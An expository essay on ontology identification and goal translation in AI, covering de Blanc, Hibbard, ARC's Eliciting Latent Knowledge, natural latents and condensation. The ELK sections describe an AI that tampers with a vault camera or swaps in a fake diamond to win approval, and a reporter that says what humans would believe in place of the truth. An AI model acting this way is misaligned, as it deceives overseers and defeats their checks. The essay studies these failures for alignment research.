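About 99 per cent of carbon atoms are carbon-12, with six protons and six neutrons. About 1.1 per cent are carbon-13, and roughly one in a trillion is carbon-14. A chemist who had never heard of neutrons would have had no opinion about whether the heavier atoms should count. If only carbon-12 counts, an ordinary diamond loses about 5 per cent of its score, because an atom contributes only if it and its four neighbours are all carbon-12, and 0.989⁵ is about 0.95. A maximiser might then put considerable effort into sorting isotopes, though the old goal doesn't determine whether it should.

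Hardly anyone would mind which answer the machine chose. Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, that is, whether we should care about it as we care about people. Someone who has met only humans and rocks can easily use the category "person". Then she learns that minds depend on parts of the brain and on particular abilities, and that chimpanzees have some of them. Chimpanzees have a smaller frontal cortex than ours, and they can plan and feel empathy but lack recursive language. Any rule that redefines "person" in terms of these parts and abilities will either include or exclude chimpanzees, even if its author never thought about them.

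Part of the problem concerns values, and a better theory of physics won't solve it. Arbital suggests separating out a formal part, such as how an agent should redefine carbon if carbon-12 were the only isotope. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, goes further and argues that "ontology identification" covers several problems of different difficulty. In some, a new model describes the same things in more or less detail, as when particles replace atoms. In others, the level of detail stays the same but the context changes, as with a gesture that is harmless in one culture and insulting in another.

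Pärnpuu also discusses goals whose object turns out not to exist. If someone asks a machine to find his sister but has no sister, the machine should find nobody. A rule that always attached the goal to the closest match might make the machine look for a cousin instead.

People go through similar changes. A believer who loses her faith may continue to help the poor for other reasons. But some people despair on learning that the universe consists of atoms, because they can't see where love or free will would fit. According to Arbital, their feelings attach to people as the brain normally represents them, and a description in terms of atoms doesn't evoke those feelings. Humans evidently do carry their goals over to a new picture of the world, though not reliably, and nobody has written down the procedure they use.

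### The corridor with an extra place

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposes a way to translate an agent's goal into a new ontology automatically. He calls it an *ontological crisis* when an agent replaces its ontology and its original goal may no longer have a clear meaning in the new one. In his example, an agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and it defines temperature by the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model that may not refer to atoms at all.

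His method applies to *finite state models*, which have a fixed number of hidden states. At each step the agent sends a motor symbol, such as "left", the model enters a new state, and the agent receives a sensor symbol that depends on that state. For a model with $n$ states, each motor symbol $x$ has an $n \times n$ matrix $T^x$. Each column lists the probabilities of the possible next states from one current state. An $s \times n$ matrix $A$ gives the probability of each of the $s$ sensor symbols in each state.

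The agent starts with an old model of $n_0$ states and a utility for each of them. It then adopts a new model of $n_1$ states, which have no utilities yet. De Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ that converts each new state into a probability distribution over old states. This is an $n_0 \times n_1$ matrix whose columns each add up to 1. If the row vector $u_0$ lists the old utilities, the new ones are

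$$u_1 = u_0\,\phi$$

so a new state that maps half to an old state worth 1 and half to one worth 0 gets a utility of 0.5.

The map should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. It should match the models exactly if they have the same structure, and nearly exactly if their structures are nearly the same. To find such a map, de Blanc adds a second map from old states to new ones. He writes it as $\phi^{-1}$, although it need not be a true inverse.

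With both maps, we can use either model to make the other's predictions. To predict the effect of action $x$ in the new model, we translate the current state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. This composite map, $\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi$, should be close to $T_1^x$. The models should also predict similar sensor readings, so $A_0\phi$ should be close to $A_1$, and $A_1\phi^{-1}$ to $A_0$.

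De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution $P$ and an approximation $Q$, it is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

which is zero when the two are identical and grows as $Q$ gives less probability to things that happen under $P$. For two matrices, he adds up the divergences of their columns. The best pair of maps minimises

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1})$$

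The formula printed in the paper differs in the two sensor terms, which are $\phi^{-1}A_0\phi$ and $\phi A_1\phi^{-1}$. The matrix dimensions in those products don't match, because $A_0$ has a row for each sensor symbol, while multiplying it by $\phi^{-1}$ would require a row for each old state. The version here follows the description in de Blanc's text.

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places. The obvious answer is that it should still stand at the right end, though he allowed that stopping one step short might be faintly plausible, since the corridor is longer than expected.

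His program started from random maps and improved them in small steps, but it got stuck at several different solutions. The table shows the best $\phi$ after ten runs, transposed so that each row shows how one new place is divided among the old ones.

| New place | Old left end | Old second place | Old third place | Old right end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
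| Middle | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each new end maps to the matching old end, the second and fourth new places map to the two old places between the ends, and the middle place maps about equally to both. The old utilities were (0, 0, 0, 1), so the new ones are (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), and the agent goes to the right end.

De Blanc observed that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information, but this holds for the ends of the corridor and not for the middle. According to his matrices, the middle place comes back as itself only 28 per cent of the time. Stepping right from the middle always takes the agent to the fourth place, but predicting the move through the old model gives that outcome a probability of only 36 per cent and gives the right end 50 per cent. No map could do much better, because the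 old model's four-place corridor has no place that is two steps from both ends.

The example works partly because the goal is about an end of the corridor, which the agent can see directly in both models. If the goal had been to stand in the second place from the left, the new utilities would have been 1 for the second place and about 0.5 for the middle. It isn't clear why the middle should be worth half.

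De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said he wanted to start discussion of the subject, not settle it. The method works only for finite state models and takes too much computation for large ones. He left open what to do if the agent's sensors or motors change, if the two models use different time steps, or if a model is continuous. He also suggested studying how people reinterpret their own values.

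The method also can't return the result that nothing in the new model matches, because each column of $\phi$ adds up to 1, so every new state has to correspond to some mixture of old ones. For the man with no sister, "no match" is the right answer. A high minimum would at least be a sign that the match was poor.

### Goals as descriptions

A designer could instead describe the goal and have the agent look for whatever fits the description. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed an agent that first learns a model of its environment and then computes utility from the model rather than from its observations. The designer specifies the goal, which might involve text, images or sounds, and an algorithm matches the specification to some structure in the learned model. In one of his examples, the agent's utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise.

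Hibbard wanted to stop agents from deceiving themselves. Ring and Orseau had described a "delusion box", which lets an agent change its own observations. They argued that an agent that maximises an observed reward would use the box, much as AIXI would fill its webcam with pictures of diamonds.

In Hibbard's first example the world has three yes/no variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$. The agent can see $s$ and $v$ but not $r$, and it scores a point whenever its action matches $r$. At each step $r$ takes the previous value of $s$, and $v$ takes the previous value of $r$. The new value of $s$ depends on the previous $r$ and $v$, with a 1 per cent chance of being reversed. An agent that watches $s$ therefore knows what $r$ will be at the next step. To score well, the agent leaves the delusion box off, because with the box on it would lose sight of $s$ and its guesses about $r$ would get worse as the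 random reversals accumulated.

The example shows that an agent can have a goal about something it never observes. But the specification was easy to match because it referred to the variable the agent doesn't observe, and there was only one. Hibbard acknowledged that a specification might fit nothing in the learned model, or several things. If nothing fits, the agent fails or keeps learning to try to find a match. This seems safer than a rule that always finds a match, but a bad match is still possible. For example, a description of diamond as hard, clear and sparkling also fits some imitations.

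Hibbard assumed matching algorithms would exist and didn't say how they would work. He thought designers would know enough about the physical world to write specifications flexible enough to find their targets. This is plausible for John Smith's health, as long as the agent's model contains something like people. If it doesn't, the hard part would be finding John Smith in the model at all.

### Causes, levels and questions

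Designers could make matching easier by restricting the agent to hypotheses whose parts people can interpret, such as networks of causes and effects. Arbital suggests that they could then show the agent pictures labelled as diamonds or other things, and define diamond as whatever causes the diamond pictures. But a picture of a diamond has many causes, including the stone, the light reflected from it, the underground pressure that formed it, and the laws of physics. A good choice of pictures might rule some of these out. For example, including a picture of an artificial diamond would rule out underground pressure.

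The restriction might also fail to keep the hypotheses readable. A network of causes can represent a computer, so the simplest network that fitted the evidence might contain a computer running an unreadable program, as happened with AIXI-atomic. A stranger problem, which Arbital calls Christiano's hack, arises if the AI can reason about distant superintelligences. One of them could simulate many copies of the AI, all seeing what the real one sees. The most probable cause of the AI's pictures would then be the simulator, which could make that cause anything it liked.

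Another proposal is to attach the goal to a higher level of the agent's model. A realistic agent would think about wings when designing an aircraft and about atoms only when doing chemistry. It might have a concept of diamond as a hard, sparkling material, linked to a lower-level description in terms of carbon. When it discovered nuclei, the lower-level description would change, but the higher-level concept could stay the same. When the Arbital entry was written, nobody had a formal theory of how an agent should assign probabilities across such levels, even with unlimited computing power. Later work on natural latents, which are variables that different models of the same data should share, is an attempt to identify which higher-level concepts would survive a change in the agent's model.

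The agent could also ask its programmers whenever it was unsure what its goal meant, which would be a sensible way to settle whether carbon-13 counts. But the agent has to know who its programmers are, and a new picture of the world can disrupt that concept too. An example on Arbital is an agent whose goal describes programmers as made of carbon atoms, and which complains that "all I can find in this universe are quantum fields". Such an agent could no longer rely on its programmers to correct its mistakes about the goal.

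A commenter on the entry was unconvinced, arguing that an agent must have learned what a programmer is from experience and could use the same method again under the new physics. More likely, the commenter thought, its beliefs about programmers would adjust automatically along with its other beliefs. The commenter considered the whole problem an artifact of the diamond example, which is so simple that people are tempted to write the goal into a hand-built model of the world. Bostrom had apparently raised much the same objection.

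This is a good answer to AIXI-atomic, whose trouble comes from a format fixed in advance. A person who learns about protons doesn't lose track of her colleagues. It is a weaker answer to the general problem, because an agent can keep an accurate concept of a diamond while its goal depends on something else. The commenter accepted that getting agents to care about things in the outside world was a real problem, but thought this was a strange way to approach it. The researcher Alex Turner's later plan for getting an AI to value diamonds also relies on training rather than a written definition.

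### The diamond in the vault

Modern AI systems learn their own internal representations, so the practical problem is finding a familiar concept in a model that nobody designed. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), presents a version of this problem in which the diamond already exists.

An AI operates the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. Its predictor uses the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People can't follow the more complicated sequences, but they can look at the predicted footage and judge whether the diamond seems safe. The AI searches for actions whose predicted footage people would approve of. Some of those actions may keep the diamond safe, but others may replace it with a fake or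 put a picture of it in front of the camera.

De Blanc's method would not help here. Suppose the old model has two states, "diamond present" and "diamond gone", and the camera always shows which is true. The new model adds a third state, in which the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it. If none of the three states ever changes into another, the maps that minimise his quantity translate the new state as "diamond present", because that is the old state with the same camera image. The agent would then rate an empty vault as highly as one that holds the diamond.

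The predictor must represent the tampering in some way to predict the footage correctly after someone has tampered with the camera. Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that would get the AI to report such facts, and called the problem of finding one *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. They limited the problem to clear cases, such as a diamond that is no longer in the room, and left out borderline ones, such as the status of carbon-14.

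The obvious method is to add a reporter, a part of the system that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on situations simple enough that they can be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly when they can't.

At least two kinds of reporter would score perfectly in that training. A *direct translator* finds the part of the predictor's model for the diamond and reports what it represents. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, for example, the translator checks whether the points occupied by the diamond are inside the vault. A *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted footage alone. The two agree whenever people can tell what happened. When someone tampers with the camera well enough to fool people, the translator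 answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". If the human trainers make mistakes, the simulator gets a better score because it copies them.

For the same reason, a reporter might answer "yes" about a box of useless specks if a person who saw only a photograph of the box would call them paperclips.

Christiano and colleagues evaluated possible solutions through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible world where it produces the wrong reporter. A method loses if it fails in even one case, however unlikely, because the researchers wanted a method that would still work for AI far more capable than people.

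The builder first tries to find training examples that would expose a human simulator. Someone could operate the vault, devise tricks that would fool an observer, and label the footage truthfully. If the camera's software has a hundred flaws, the operator might exploit one the observer never thinks of, and a simulator of that observer would answer wrongly. The breaker replies with a simulator of a more careful observer who checks all hundred flaws. This simulator passes the training but misses any attack that depends on physics people don't know. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the training process that produced the predictor may find useful patterns more efficiently than any process people can follow.

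The builder next proposes that people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, even if they could never have discovered it themselves. But the best model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", so people who adopted it could predict the footage very well and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room. This is ontology identification again, and Christiano and colleagues devoted most of the remaining discussion to it. They thought a clean replacement of one physics by another was a useful picture but not very likely. They worried more about models that work in messy ways, with parts people wouldn't recognise as concepts at all.

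The builder can also try penalising complexity, which might make training favour the translator when both reporters fit the data. A translator needs only a kind of dictionary, while a simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. The breaker then imagines a much larger predictor. As the predictor's concepts move further from ours, the translator needs a longer dictionary, but the simulator's model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the simulator eventually becomes the simpler of the two.

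A penalty for computing time fails in a similar way, though Christiano and colleagues considered it more promising. The translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, and well-chosen hard training questions might give the translator a lasting advantage.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising reporters that wait for the final footage, since an honest reporter could answer as soon as the predictor had worked out where the diamond was. In the paper's counterexample, a robber first makes the camera permanently show a safe diamond and only later decides whether to steal it. What people will believe is settled before that decision, so a reporter that says what people will believe can answer even sooner than an honest one.

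These counterexamples show that none of the methods is guaranteed to work, but they do not show how often real training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues were very unsure how much of ELK's remaining difficulty was due to ontology identification, and suggested it might be anything from 5 to 50 per cent. They were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would have made significant progress or would clearly understand why the problem was hard.

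### ELK in 2025 and 2026

The problem was still unsolved in 2026, when Friedl, Ward and colleagues published a theorem about it in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe the agent, its environment and its evaluator with diagrams of causes, decisions and rewards. They call an answer honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs as well as possible will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that simulates it.

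The second result holds for any training method that is "indifferent" between agents that perform equally well on the training examples. Real training methods are not indifferent, because they have inductive biases, one of which might favour honesty. So the theorem is weaker than the paper's title. It rules out certainty based on behaviour alone, and it would not apply to a method that used information about the agents' internal workings to choose between them.

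Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same set of variables. This removes ontology identification from the problem, and they acknowledge that ELK may be hard even to define without this assumption. If an agent's model has no variable for diamonds, the model doesn't define a most probable answer to a question about them.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) presents a method intended to use simulation. During training, the language model learns to respond to evaluators of varying quality instead of fitting a single standard. Its operators then ask for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. This is meant to make the model draw on what it knows, including things that none of the actual evaluators could check. Whether it works depends on how the model extends the pattern beyond the evaluators it saw in training, since it might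 treat the ideal evaluator as a very careful person who can still be fooled by a rigged camera.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) moved towards explaining how neural networks produce their outputs. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, its follow-up to the 2021 report, aimed to distinguish a prediction that the diamond will stay in the vault from a prediction that it will only appear to. If researchers understood why the predictor normally expects to see a diamond, they could raise an alarm whenever it expected one for a different reason, without first having to find its concept of a diamond. But the normal explanation might involve the predictor's own diamond-like concept, which people would reject if they understood it.

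By 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had adopted a more concrete goal. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes it as outperforming random sampling at understanding what neural networks do. Sampling means running a network on many random inputs and assuming that it behaves similarly on the rest. That assumption is risky if the network behaves badly only in rare cases. ARC instead tries to estimate the network's average behaviour from its internal structure.

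Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported on this work in June 2026 in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. ARC had an algorithm that beat sampling for a simple kind of network, on average over random settings of its weights. Trained networks are harder because their weights are far from random, and Winer wrote that the group didn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to use that extra structure. The plan for detecting wrong reasons was mostly "on the back burner", and nobody had turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

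Christiano returned to lead ARC later in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he wrote that everything a neural network does very likely has a good explanation, but he put the chance that finding such explanations is practical below 50 per cent. He gave ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary.

Even if this work succeeded, ARC's plan would still require a well-defined function that scores a model's outputs, or states of the world, by how good they are, a problem the diamond example was meant to avoid. Winer wrote that the group had spent very little time on this problem recently, and considered it the most neglected part of the agenda.

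## When two minds must share a concept: the mathematical results

An agent that adopts a new model of the world can keep its goal about paperclips only if something in the new model corresponds to a paperclip. De Blanc's method always produced a match, even when no good one existed, and Hibbard left the matching to algorithms he did not describe. Since 2020, several researchers have looked for conditions under which a good match must exist.

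There is no such guarantee in general. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in 1975 that two theories can agree about every observation and still have quite different contents. A coin of unknown bias gives a small example. One model of the coin contains a number for the bias, treats every value as equally likely at the start, and revises its estimate after each flip. Another model contains no bias at all. It only counts past results, and after $h$ heads in $n$ flips it gives the next flip a probability of heads of

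$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

After seven heads in ten flips, both models give a 2/3 probability of heads on the next flip. Their predictions also match after every other sequence, so nobody could tell from a machine's predictions which model it was using. But someone who wanted the machine to make coins with a bias of 0.6 would need to know, because only one of the models has an obvious way to represent that goal.

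The bias is a *latent variable*, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that a model uses to explain what people do observe. Trees, cars and paperclips are latent variables in the same sense, because our eyes receive light and we infer the objects from it.

### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) argued that human values depend mostly on latent variables in people's own models of the world. For example, people want others to be happy, not just to look happy, even strangers they will never meet. An AI that tried to satisfy such a wish would have to pursue something defined only inside a human's model. The *pointers problem* is to work out which things in the world, or in another mind's model, these variables correspond to, and what "correspond" means.

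Some of the concepts people's values depend on correspond to nothing in the world. Suppose a woman wants ghosts to be happy. Convincing her that they are happy wouldn't satisfy the wish, because it is about the ghosts, not her beliefs. But if ghosts don't exist, nothing else would satisfy it either. An AI could use her model of the world and inherit its mistakes, or use a better model and be unable to find the thing she cares about.

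Teaching an AI to value something is hard even when the thing exists. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one of these worlds, a genocide is under way in a distant country. Only a few of the pictures show it, and those are of news broadcasts. The AI may conclude that people prefer that mass killings stay out of the news.

The AI could ask people to rank its possible actions instead, but they would have to foresee what each action leads to. Some actions might not fit into their model of the world, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a medieval farmer's. The AI could also watch how people behave, but people act on their estimates of the world, so their behaviour doesn't show what they would want if those estimates were wrong. It also doesn't show how much they care about anyone their choices never affect.

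Wentworth considered this the main conceptual barrier to building AI that does what people want. He wrote that the difficult part is the pointers, not the values. The problem looks less hopeless for paperclips than for ghosts, since paperclips exist. He thought some latent variables, such as trees, clearly do correspond to patterns in the world. An alien with a radically different model could still notice that it learns something about other trees by examining one.

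### The natural abstraction hypothesis

An *abstraction* is a summary that leaves out most of the detail, as "the gas is at 20 °C" leaves out the speed of each molecule. Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* extends the point about trees to abstractions in general. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay that argues against the hypothesis, quotes a short statement of it: we should expect a wide variety of minds to converge on certain summaries that are useful for prediction.

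Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, conclude from three kinds of evidence that minds share concepts by default, at least to a large extent. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down what it could refer to before they heard it. Neural networks seem to contain representations of many human concepts. Different networks seem to arrive at similar internal representations.

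The evidence from babies only weakly supports a claim about AI, because babies have the same kind of brain as the people who teach them to speak. The evidence from networks is more relevant, though many of those networks learned from text people wrote and photographs people chose to take. Critics also complain that the hypothesis is hard to refute, since a claim about "a wide variety" of minds allows any number of exceptions. Even if most concepts are shared, a designer would still want to know which ones.

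### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem about two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who each have a model of the same two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Their models give the observations the same probabilities but may explain them with completely different latent variables. Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could in principle work out the value of hers.

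The theorem uses two conditions. A latent $\Lambda$ *mediates* between the observations if it accounts for all dependence between them, so that they are independent once we know it:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

For example, the bias of a die mediates between its rolls. If we don't know the bias, a run of sixes makes another six more likely, but if we do know it, the earlier rolls don't help us predict the next one.

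A latent $\Lambda'$ is *redundant* if each observation is enough to determine it without the other. In symbols, there are functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ such that

$$\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, as long as any one patch shows the colour.

A *natural latent* meets both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas that has settled in a closed container. Measuring any fair-sized chunk of the gas gives the same temperature, so temperature is redundant. Collisions scramble how the molecules move, so once we know the temperature, the details of one chunk tell us almost nothing about a chunk some distance away. Temperature therefore mediates too, at least approximately.

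The central result is that a mediator determines anything redundant. To see why, suppose that $\Lambda$ mediates and $\Lambda'$ is redundant, and fix $\Lambda$ at some value $\lambda$. The observations are now independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent as well. If $\Lambda'$ could still take two different values, $a$ and $b$, there would be some chance that $X_1$ gave $a$ while $X_2$ gave $b$:

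$$P(f_1(X_1)=a \mid \lambda)\;P(f_2(X_2)=b \mid \lambda) > 0$$

But $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are always equal, because both are $\Lambda'$. So once we know $\Lambda$, only one value of $\Lambda'$ is possible.

Suppose Alice's latent is natural and Bob's latent mediates, as it must if it fully explains how the observations are related. Alice's latent is redundant because it is natural, so Bob's latent determines it. This holds for any mediating latent Bob uses, even if he keeps track of every molecule.

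Conversely, if Alice's latent mediates but isn't natural, she can't be sure of a translation. Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent, since $X_1$ trivially mediates between itself and anything else, and Alice's latent would then have to be a function of $X_1$ alone. He could also use $X_2$, in which case hers would have to be a function of $X_2$ alone. Together these requirements are the redundancy condition, so Alice is guaranteed a translation if and only if her latent is natural.

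The model that only counts coin flips does roughly what Bob does here, because it stores the observations. After ten flips, the counts give only a rough estimate of the bias. But two runs of a thousand flips each would give nearly the same estimate, so the bias is close to being a natural latent between them. Someone who wanted coins with a bias of 0.6 could get a close estimate of the bias from the counts, even though the model has no variable for it.

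Real cases are nearly always approximate like this, and the theorem allows for it. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors by entropy, which is the uncertainty that remains, in bits. A fair coin flip has one bit of it. If mediation fails by at most $\epsilon_m$ bits and redundancy by at most $\epsilon_r$, then someone who knows the mediator has at most

$$\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_r$$

bits of uncertainty about the redundant latent. In their example, Carol flips a biased coin a thousand times, notes which side came up more often, and does the same again. Both batches nearly always favour the same side, unless the coin is almost fair. If every bias is equally likely at the start, one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the other. The theorem then says that the bias determines the winning side to within about 0.12 bits. A yes-or-no guess that is right 59 times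 in 60 leaves about the same amount.

Often there is no natural latent. The heights of two brothers are related, but you can't tell from either height alone exactly what they have in common, so nothing satisfies both conditions. When a natural latent does exist, Wentworth and Lorell suggest, as an intuition rather than a theorem, that many kinds of mind will tend to use it. It contains the least information that can explain how the observations are related, which would suit a mind with limited capacity. It also contains all the information that the observations share, which would suit a mind that can't rely on any single observation.

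### Two boxes of paperclips

Clips from a single machine fit Wentworth and Lorell's conditions well, though they don't discuss paperclips. Suppose the machine makes one of eight equally likely designs, and we take two boxes of its clips. We can work out the design from either box. Once we know it, the remaining differences, such as a scratch on one clip or a slightly wide bend in another, don't help us predict anything about the other box. The design is therefore a natural latent, and specifying it takes three bits. Any mind that fully explained the resemblance between the boxes would have to hold those three bits, even if it thought in terms of atoms or a physics we don't know.

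The result depends on which boxes we compare. If the clips in both were made from the same unusually shiny roll of wire, the boxes have the shine in common as well as the design, so the natural latent is the two together. A learner that has seen only shiny clips has the same problem. The theorem doesn't help it, because anyone who explains what those two boxes have in common must include the shine. Comparing boxes of clips made from different rolls of wire would separate the design from the shine.

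The theorem doesn't settle whether a staple is a paperclip. Staples from one machine also share a design, so Alice and Bob could have matching concepts of both the clip's design and the staple's. They could still disagree about whether one word should cover both, even if they agreed about every box.

The guarantee also leaves out the objects that a maximiser would be most likely to build, because it applies only to observations that both minds predict in the same way. Alice and Bob may have the same expectations about every box in the stationery cupboard but differ about a clip of 6,700 atoms. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes similar questions in machine learning: how the variation in observed data determines the latent structure, and how that structure determines what to expect in unobserved conditions.

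The tolerance for small errors is less reassuring when a maximiser uses the concept than when a scientist does. Suppose Alice's concept and Bob's are yes-or-no judgements that differ in one case in a million. Knowing Bob's verdict then leaves only about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty about Alice's, so by this measure the translation is almost perfect. But the measure weights each case by how often it normally occurs. If the rare cases where the concepts differ are easy to make, a maximiser using Bob's concept could produce nothing else.

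A similar problem arises with the diamond in the vault. If a camera and a scale both show whether the diamond is there, its presence is a natural latent between them. Once a thief has rigged the camera, the footage no longer shows whether the diamond is there, so the redundancy condition fails. Rigging may be so rare that the average error stays tiny, but the owners most need an accurate answer when the camera has been rigged.

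The theorem also doesn't constrain Bob's goal. His latent contains everything in Alice's, but it may contain much more, and his goal may depend entirely on what hers lacks.

### Choosing the observations

Alice and Bob also have to agree on how to divide the world into $X_1$ and $X_2$, because a different division can make a natural latent disappear. In the gas example, a chunk of a million molecules gives the temperature to within about a quarter of a degree. But the energy of a single molecule typically differs from the average by about 80 per cent, so a mind that treated each molecule as a separate observation could not work out the temperature from any one of them.

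Critics of Wentworth's earlier work gave another example. Two particles are always on the same side of some point, so the position of either one reveals which side. Physicists might equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The centre of mass still reveals the side, but the distance doesn't, so the side is no longer redundant. Wentworth replied that the physical world has a strongly preferred division into small regions of space, because causes act locally. The critics were not convinced that this covers every reasonable description.

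Locality seems a good enough answer for boxes of paperclips, since everyone can see where one box ends and the other begins. It is less clear how to apply it to goals such as fairness or friendship, where the relevant observations aren't already divided into separate groups.

A more serious objection is that information can be present without being accessible. Under the theorem, Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, but no computer may be able to evaluate that function in a reasonable time. The product of two large prime numbers determines the primes, for example, but ordinary computers have no known fast way to recover them. Bob's model might contain the concept of a paperclip in a form that is similarly hard to recover. The same critics raised this point about the earlier theorems, and Wentworth accepted it. The 2025 theorem is also purely about information, so it doesn't remove the difficulty.

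Some critics think the hypothesis fails in another way. They expect very powerful AIs to develop concepts similar to one another's but not to ours, because the AIs will need to predict the world far more accurately than we do. The theorem is compatible with this. It requires Alice and Bob to agree only about $X_1$ and $X_2$, so a machine that understands physics much better than we do could still share our concept of a clip's design, though most of its concepts might have no human counterpart.

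### Condensation

Each natural latent describes a single concept, but real concepts overlap and form layers. Sam Eisenstat's *condensation* (2025) is a theory of how to organise a whole system of concepts. According to *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026), the theory claims that there is roughly a right answer to what the concepts in some data are, and that any two agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on it.

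*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) compares the theory to an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The clerks keep the answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. For each visitor, a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible.

Suppose some visitors ask about fluid mechanics, some about population dynamics, and some about both. Each subject takes 100 pages to explain, including the same 30-page introduction to differential equations. The desk could organise its notebooks in three ways.

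| Notebooks | Pages for one subject | Pages for both |
|---|---|---|
| One for each subject | 100 | 200 |
| A single combined notebook | 170 | 170 |
| A shared notebook and two short ones | 100 | 170 |

Only the last arrangement, in which differential equations are a separate concept, is as short as possible for every visitor. The combined notebook would be enough for ordinary data compression, which minimises only the total length.

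In the mathematical version, the questions are variables $X_i$ and the notebooks are latent variables $Y_A$, where $A$ is the set of questions on the tag. The cost of answering a set of questions $B$ is

$$\sum_{A \cap B \neq \emptyset} H\!\left(Y_A \mid Y_{\supsetneq A}\right)$$

where $H$ is entropy and $Y_{\supsetneq A}$ stands for all the notebooks that have every tag in $A$ and at least one more. A clerk who fetches a specialised notebook always fetches the broader ones too, so the specialised one needn't repeat them. The cost can never be less than $H(X_B)$, the information in the answers themselves. If it equals that minimum for every set of questions, the condensation is perfect.

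If two perfect condensations describe the same variables, then any latent in either one, taken together with all the broader latents above it, is a function of the corresponding bundle in the other. *A summary of condensation* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement of two natural latents is a special case of this result. A natural latent is like a single notebook that has every tag, with the leftover details of each observation in a separate notebook.

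Gillen and Chiang illustrate the layers with 36 points on a plane, arranged in four clusters of the same shape, which form two groups. A model that predicts each point from the earlier ones can describe the data as a whole very well, but it describes most smaller sets of points poorly. A model with latents for the centre of each group, the centre of each cluster and the common shape does much better. It is still slightly worse than the optimum, because a single point doesn't determine its cluster's centre exactly. Paperclips might have similar layers, with one latent for what all wire clips have in common and others for particular designs.

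Demski lists several limits. Some data have no perfect condensation, or even an approximate one. The theory counts the text that clerks fetch but not the work of understanding it, so, like the natural latents theorem, it leaves out how much computation is needed. The results also depend on an artificial rule about fetching every notebook with a matching tag. Demski reports that Eisenstat finds Wentworth's approach too objective and is more interested in what different agents have in common than in a single correct way to represent the world. Even so, Eisenstat's theorems give conditions under which there is one correct set of latents.

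The match between concepts may also be looser than one to one. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, considers a random walk, a path that moves up or down by chance at each step. One mind might summarise the path by its height at certain moments, and another by its height at different moments, and neither choice is better. Each summary in one system depends on a few in the other, so the two minds can translate between them, but not one summary at a time. He expects similar trouble with pictures, where a latent for a tree's position might be hard to separate from latents for its branches. His worked example of a strong match involves the biases of many dice, and he calls for less artificial examples.

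### Rival accounts

Other theories make different assumptions about what a concept is. A good deal of machine learning research concerns *identifiability*, the question of when data determine a concept unambiguously. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) builds a theory of this kind on evidence that neural networks often represent human concepts linearly, roughly as directions in the space of their internal activity. This gives a machine's concepts a definite form, which natural latents lack, but it relies on a pattern observed in current networks that other minds might not share.

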